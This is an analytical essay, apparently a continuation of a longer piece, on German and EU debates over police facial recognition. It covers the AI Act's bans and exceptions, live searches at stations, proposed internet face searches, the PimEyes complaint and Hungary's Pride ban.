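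In the Hamburg case, police were looking for violent offenders, yet they processed the faces of more than 100,000 people to find them. A rule about whom police may look for does not protect the other people in the footage. Ruf argues that searches of recordings can deter people even more than live searches, because someone at a demonstration cannot know who will analyse the video years later.

The club also worries about future governments. In their open letter of March 2024, the Humanistische Union, the CCC and 15 other groups wrote that democratic forces must minimise the opportunities for institutions to abuse their power, especially in the current political climate. Marx told the committee that the technology would be an excellent tool for persecuting political opponents. A government bent on persecution could repeal a ban, but it would then have to buy and install the systems. If the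 country had already used them for years under narrow exceptions, the government would only have to change the rules.

### Faces that nobody can replace

Marx and Neumann write that nobody can secure biometric databases effectively and permanently, and that people cannot change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Elsewhere in the statement, they point out that criminals increasingly target public bodies, encrypting their files and threatening to publish sensitive data.

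The comparison with a password is only partly right, because a password is secret until someone leaks it and anyone in the street can photograph a face. A thief who steals a police database gains the link between a face and a name, and learns that police have a file on that person. Ruf adds that many people use biometric features to log in to devices and services, where stolen data could do further damage.

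A live search that deletes every non-match at once creates no database of passers-by, so this argument mainly concerns watchlists and stored recordings. Police also already have large collections. The BKA held portraits of three million people without needing cameras in stations, and a ban on remote identification would not require it to delete them. Ruf's narrower claim is easier to defend. She argues that once police may search public places for faces, they have reason to build larger databases and keep footage for longer.

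### Writing the ban into German law

The AI Act allows stricter national rules, and Marx and Neumann based their request on this, as the March letter to members of the Bundestag had done. The letter's signatories included Amnesty International, Wikimedia Deutschland, the Catholic charity Caritas and an umbrella group of legal aid organisations for football fans.

Both texts cite the coalition agreement between the governing Social Democrats, Greens and FDP. According to Marx and Neumann, the parties had agreed to rule out biometric recognition in public places. The Humanistische Union letter states more exactly that the parties wanted to rule it out through European law. The signatories argued that since the EU had not fully done so, a national ban was now the right means. The coalition had also rejected the use of biometrics for surveillance in general. A German ban would therefore fit the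 agreement, though neither passage commits the coalition to one.

Marx and Neumann refer to the GFF for the wording of the ban. Ruf proposed adding the same sentence to two sections of the BDSG, prohibiting both companies and authorities from processing personal data through remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces. This would also cover features such as gait and voice, which the AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of face images does not cover. Richter doubted whether the ban could include companies, because the bill was removing private operators from the BDSG's section on video surveillance and the same might have to apply to facial recognition. Ruf replied that ordinary video surveillance does not in itself capture biometric data, and that the GDPR expressly allows countries to add restrictions for such data.

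She included recordings because a live search locates a person at one moment, while retrospective searches can build a detailed profile of someone's movements over a long period. That is a good reason to restrict searches through weeks of station footage, but a weaker one to stop police from comparing one picture of an unknown robber with stored photographs. Her wording might also prohibit that comparison if the picture came from a public place. Ruf herself lists the factors the Constitutional Court uses to judge how serious an intrusion is, including how many people it affects and whether they gave cause for it. By those two factors, a search that starts from one suspect's picture is much less serious than one that scans a crowd.

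The ban would also have had gaps. Under Germany's division of powers, the Bundestag can bind state police when they investigate crimes, but not when they act to prevent danger. A state could still allow its police to run live biometric searches for someone planning an attack. To limit the effect of such searches, Ruf wanted to stop federal authorities and criminal investigators from using the data gathered, even as a lead. Because more specific federal laws override the BDSG, a later Bundestag could also authorise facial recognition in a separate statute without repealing the ban. A complete ban would have required all sixteen states to pass their own bans and later parliaments to keep all the bans in place.

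## Whether the AI Act has limited facial recognition since 2024

Supporters of the AI Act expected it to confine police facial recognition to a few serious cases, while critics expected governments to use its exceptions to justify new powers. In Germany, the critics have mostly been right. Marx and Neumann asked for a ban in June 2024, but the Bundestag has since authorised live searches at railway stations, and the government also wants police to search the internet for faces. However, the live-search power is fairly narrow, and the BKA accepts that the Act prevents it from building its own face database.

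### From the proposed ban to the security package

The ban never became law. The Bundestag had not finished work on the data protection bill when the coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP broke up in November 2024, and the bill lapsed with the early election that followed.

By then the coalition had changed its mind about biometric surveillance. After an attacker stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen in August 2024, the coalition proposed a "security package" that would let police search the internet for faces and voices.

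Marx, not Neumann, responded for the club. In heise's *CCC considers instructions for sabotaging surveillance*, he accuses the government of letting fascists drive it and says that if the bill passes, "we will have to lead people to sabotage and shut down surveillance measures". The statement he had signed with Neumann does not go that far. Thirteen organisations, including the CCC and Amnesty International, backed a campaign to hold the coalition to its original agreement. AlgorithmWatch told heise that the package would not prevent a single crime. Nobody could know that, since identifying an attacker may prevent a second attack.

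The Bundestag passed the package in October 2024, but the part with the internet search failed the same day in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The states led by the CDU and CSU withheld their votes because they thought the package too weak, not because of the AI Act, whose prohibitions did not yet apply.

### Live searches in Frankfurt and at railway stations

The state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 Frankfurt police began using live facial recognition on cameras around the main station. With a judge's order, they may use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack. These purposes closely follow those in Article 5 of the AI Act.

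Frankfurt's system improves on Saxony's covert searches because the AI Act now requires a specific law and the public in Frankfurt at least knows where the cameras are. Whether Marx and Neumann were right to predict permanent surveillance depends on how often judges sign orders and how long those orders last. If one order follows another, the cameras will scan the whole district every day, even though each search is narrow.

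The federal government followed a year later. In July 2026 the governing CDU/CSU and SPD proposed an amendment to the Federal Police Act that would let officers match live camera images, according to *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026), a news item on an investor website. The Bundestag passed the bill within days, as taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported, but overlooked that it needed a majority of all members, not just those present. Hausding (2026), in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, announced a repeat of the final vote for 25 September. This time 322 members voted in favour, six more than necessary, with 134 against and 118 abstentions. The Bundesrat also approved the law.

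According to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026), the Federal Police may use live facial recognition "in special situations of danger" at stations and other places it is responsible for. In the debate, supporters cited the search for an abducted child, the kind of case that Marx and Neumann had left out of their statement. The law also allows the use of software to detect suspicious movements, such as someone drawing a knife, and helpless people falling onto the tracks. Such software does not need to identify anyone, but it normalises automatic analysis of everyone on the platform.

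Supporters of the AI Act can point out that Germany has not authorized everything the Act allows. The Act would also allow live searches for suspects in serious crimes, whereas the federal power, as the newspaper describes it, is for averting danger. Critics can answer that the Bundestag went from discussing a ban to permitting live searches at stations in only two years.

It is harder to show that the Act caused this expansion. Seehofer wanted broad use of facial recognition after the Südkreuz trial in 2018, and Saxony passed its law in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. German politicians therefore already had the idea, but the Act gave them a list of purposes that they could copy into a national law and describe as compatible with fundamental rights.

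### The plan to search the internet for faces

The new government of CDU/CSU and SPD revived the other half of the 2024 plan. In their May 2025 coalition agreement, the parties promised to let security authorities retrospectively compare biometric data with publicly accessible internet data, including with AI. The interior ministry had drafts ready in June 2025, and the government presented a revised package in late April 2026.

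Until now, police could compare a suspect's picture only with their own collections, such as INPOL. Someone who has never been in trouble with the police is unlikely to appear there, but may well appear in a sports club's team photo. The bills would give the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators access to such pictures, and the migration office could use them to identify asylum seekers. The 2025 drafts excluded real-time matching but allowed police to look for contacts, victims and witnesses as well as suspects.

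Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026) reports that opponents of the bills had collected more than 167,000 signatures by the first reading in July 2026. When the interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September, their views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). The Bundestag had not yet voted on the bills then.

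Some states have moved faster. Jennissen (2026) describes in *KI für alle* a wave of federal and state laws that would bring AI into investigations, put public places under automated surveillance and turn the internet into a police database. Berlin's CDU and SPD have already written biometric matching with internet images into the city's police law. Glismann (2026) reported in *Linke und Grüne ziehen vor den Verfassungsgerichtshof* that in August 2026 the Left and the Greens asked Berlin's constitutional court to review it.

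### Whether a search can work without a database

If police cannot search the internet for a face without a database built by untargeted scraping, the federal bills may permit something the AI Act forbids. AlgorithmWatch therefore commissioned a technical report from Dirk Lewandowski, a professor at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences who studies search engines.

Search engines collect and index web pages in advance instead of looking through the web when a user types a query. As Lewandowski (2025) explains in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, a program called a crawler starts with a list of web addresses, downloads the pages, extracts the links, and visits those too. The search engine stores what the crawler finds and builds an index, which works like the index of a book and avoids the need to go through every page for one word. For a face search, the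 preparation includes turning each face into a template, and the user's query runs against these stored templates.

Lewandowski considers what would happen if police did not store the pictures. A crawler could download each picture, compare it with the suspect's face and delete it. But Google's image search already held more than ten billion pictures in 2010. At 1,000 pictures a second, a search through ten billion would take almost four months, and police would have to start again for the next suspect. More computers would speed this up, but website operators would probably block a crawler that made so many requests. Pictures would also appear and disappear online during the search.

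The alternatives are not much better. Police could restrict the crawler to certain websites, but a single large platform may hold billions of pictures. They could use platforms' programming interfaces, but few platforms offer one, and those that do restrict access. Or they could run the suspect's photo through an ordinary image search engine and check the results biometrically, but such engines look for similar captions or similar-looking pictures, so the right person would rarely be among the results. Lewandowski concludes that a practical search needs a database. Under his broad definition, anyone who systematically stores more than one item has created a database, however briefly they keep it.

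A member of the Bundestag asked parliament's research service to check this. The service consulted three more experts for its paper *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), which does not represent parliament's view. They agreed that searching the open web without some lasting store of data is not practical now or in the near future. Storing the information in a neural network's weights might avoid the need for a conventional database, but the experts considered such ideas largely theoretical.

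The service, which had not asked any police officers, added that police may have lower standards for what is practicable. An investigator who knows a suspect's home town and football club can search far fewer pictures, and may accept a slow and incomplete search if there is no other lead. That is plausible for a few important cases, but such a search would not give police the quick search of the whole internet that makes the plan attractive.

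### Whether Article 5(1)(e) forbids it

Lewandowski's report says that the AI Act forbids such databases "without exception". The research service considered this too sweeping. It first found that the Act's national security exemption did not apply to the government's drafts. The EU's Court of Justice interprets national security narrowly, and although fighting terrorism can fall under it, the drafts also covered ordinary crime and asylum seekers. The Act therefore applies, and whether it bans the databases depends on three conditions.

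| Condition for the ban | Does an internet face search meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone creates or expands a facial recognition database | Yes, because a practical search needs one |
| They do so by untargeted scraping | Probably, if they collect faces before there is a case |
| An AI system creates or expands the database | Disputed |

On the first two conditions, the service relied on the Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025. They say that a temporary database still counts as a database, which makes it harder for police to avoid the ban by collecting pictures for one search and deleting them afterwards. The guidelines also say that posting one's own photos on social media does not count as agreeing to have them put in such a database.

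But the guidelines define "untargeted" narrowly, as working like a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much data as possible without focusing on particular people or groups. Under the bills, police would need a factual basis for suspecting a specific crime before they could run a search. This requirement does not make the scraping targeted, because somebody has to collect millions of other people's faces before the search. The service thought police could lawfully build a new database for each case, covering only a defined group, but doubted that they would find this useful because of the extra work and delay. One legal commentary also argues that scraping remains untargeted if the group is large and vague enough.

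The third condition is the weakest part of AlgorithmWatch's case. A crawler can follow links and download pictures by fixed rules, without AI. The criminal law scholar Christian Rückert, whom the research service quotes, says that such databases are built this way and that the ban therefore does not cover them. The guidelines also exempt scraping that involves no AI.

According to the commentary the service cites, a folder of downloaded photographs is not a facial recognition database until it has been processed enough to identify people. Modern systems do this with neural networks, which are AI. The service notes that older methods can extract facial features without AI, but police would then have to accept less accurate matches or argue that making the templates is not part of building the database. The service concluded that if police use an AI-supported process, there is much to suggest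 that the ban applies. On this reading, Lewandowski's "without exception" is legally wrong but close to right for any system that police would actually want. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it had not done so when the service finished its paper in January 2026.

The ban also covers only faces, so it would not apply to a database of voices scraped from the internet, but the bills would let police search for voices too.

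### The government's answer

The government's drafts avoid the problem by using the term "automated application for data processing", which may or may not mean AI. Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, praised this open wording at the September hearing. She said police could use an outside provider such as PimEyes, a face search engine, and so avoid collecting and storing the images themselves, which the AI Act forbids.

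Link's answer contains the clearest sign so far that the Act restrains a German authority. The BKA does not claim that it may scrape the internet and build its own database. But under the proposed solution, police could run the same search on someone else's database. Köver (2026) objects in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that the providers also break the AI Act, so the BKA would rely on companies that do what it may not do itself.

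Article 5(1)(e) covers only systems that create or expand a database, so the BKA could argue that a customer who uploads one photograph is merely searching a finished database. That argument is hard to sustain if the service keeps scanning the web, because the customer is then using a system that continually expands its database.

Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills on other grounds. He told the committee that they clearly separate publicly accessible data from private communications and let police retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch replied that the duties to delete data would achieve nothing in practice because everyone would have to assume that their face was in the database.

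The government also relies on the Constitutional Court's decisions on video surveillance and number plate checks. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, told the committee that these decisions do not apply to internet face searches and that the safeguards in the bills are insufficient. Unlike a number plate check, an internet search can reveal a person's friends, hobbies and political activities. According to Köver, almost all the experts except those from the police wanted changes.

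### PimEyes and the Hamburg authority

PimEyes, the company that Link named, offers the same kind of face search as Clearview and has been the subject of a complaint since July 2020. According to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), a post on the CCC's website, Hamburg's data protection authority considered the service unlawful but closed the case in November 2025. The club says the authority gave up because it suspected it could not enforce any measures. PimEyes has been based at various times in Poland, the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai.

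On 30 April 2026 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a lawsuit against the authority with the club's support. The claimant is Marx, who had earlier pursued Clearview through the same office. He said that the protection of fundamental rights becomes optional if authorities fail to act on such clear violations. The club wants data protection authorities to act against the providers of face search engines and the companies that supply them with services. Acting against suppliers is more practical, because a hosting company or payment service in the EU is easier to reach than an owner in the Seychelles.

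The complaint concerns the GDPR, so its failure is at most indirect evidence about the AI Act. But the Act's ban on untargeted scraping has applied since February 2025 and PimEyes is still in business. An authority enforcing the ban would face the same difficulty with a company that keeps moving. The club believes years of inaction have made such services look normal enough to serve as a model for legislation. Link's remarks to the committee, five months after the lawsuit began, supported that view.

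Marx speaks for the club in this case too. No recent comment by Neumann on PimEyes or the German bills has turned up.

### The delayed rules for recordings

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's rules on retrospective searches, the kind of facial recognition that police use most, from August 2026 to December 2027. The same delay applies to other duties for high-risk systems, such as having two people confirm a match. The bans on live searches and untargeted scraping stayed in force.

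In a case from Ulm, a police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists allegedly used facial recognition to identify people at a demonstration who had nothing to do with the case (Rochel, 2026, *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden*). The GFF considers this unlawful and accuses the police of a fishing expedition.

If the allegation is true, the case shows the danger to anonymous protest that Marx and Neumann described. Article 26(10) could have helped, because bystanders at a demonstration are not suspects. But police might have argued that the search was part of a criminal investigation, and they could have requested approval afterwards. For now, anyone challenging such a search must rely on data protection law, criminal procedure and the constitution.

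### Hungary and Budapest Pride

A harder test of the Act came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament changed the law so that police could ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

Scanning the crowd live to fine people would have breached Article 5, because attending a banned march is not among the crimes for which the Act allows live searches. But Hungarian police normally send still pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. The government could describe that as a retrospective search, and the Act's rules on those did not yet apply. Civil rights groups argued that a comparison soon after the event should count as real time. The Act's boundary between real-time and retrospective searches was vague enough to allow both readings.

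The Hungarian law was still in force when more than 100,000 people defied the ban and marched through Budapest on 28 June 2025. Police later said they would not take action against the participants. This was more likely because of the size of the crowd than because of the AI Act, which had not stopped the government from passing the law or threatening people with it. The threat alone may have kept some people at home, although turnout was far higher than in earlier years.
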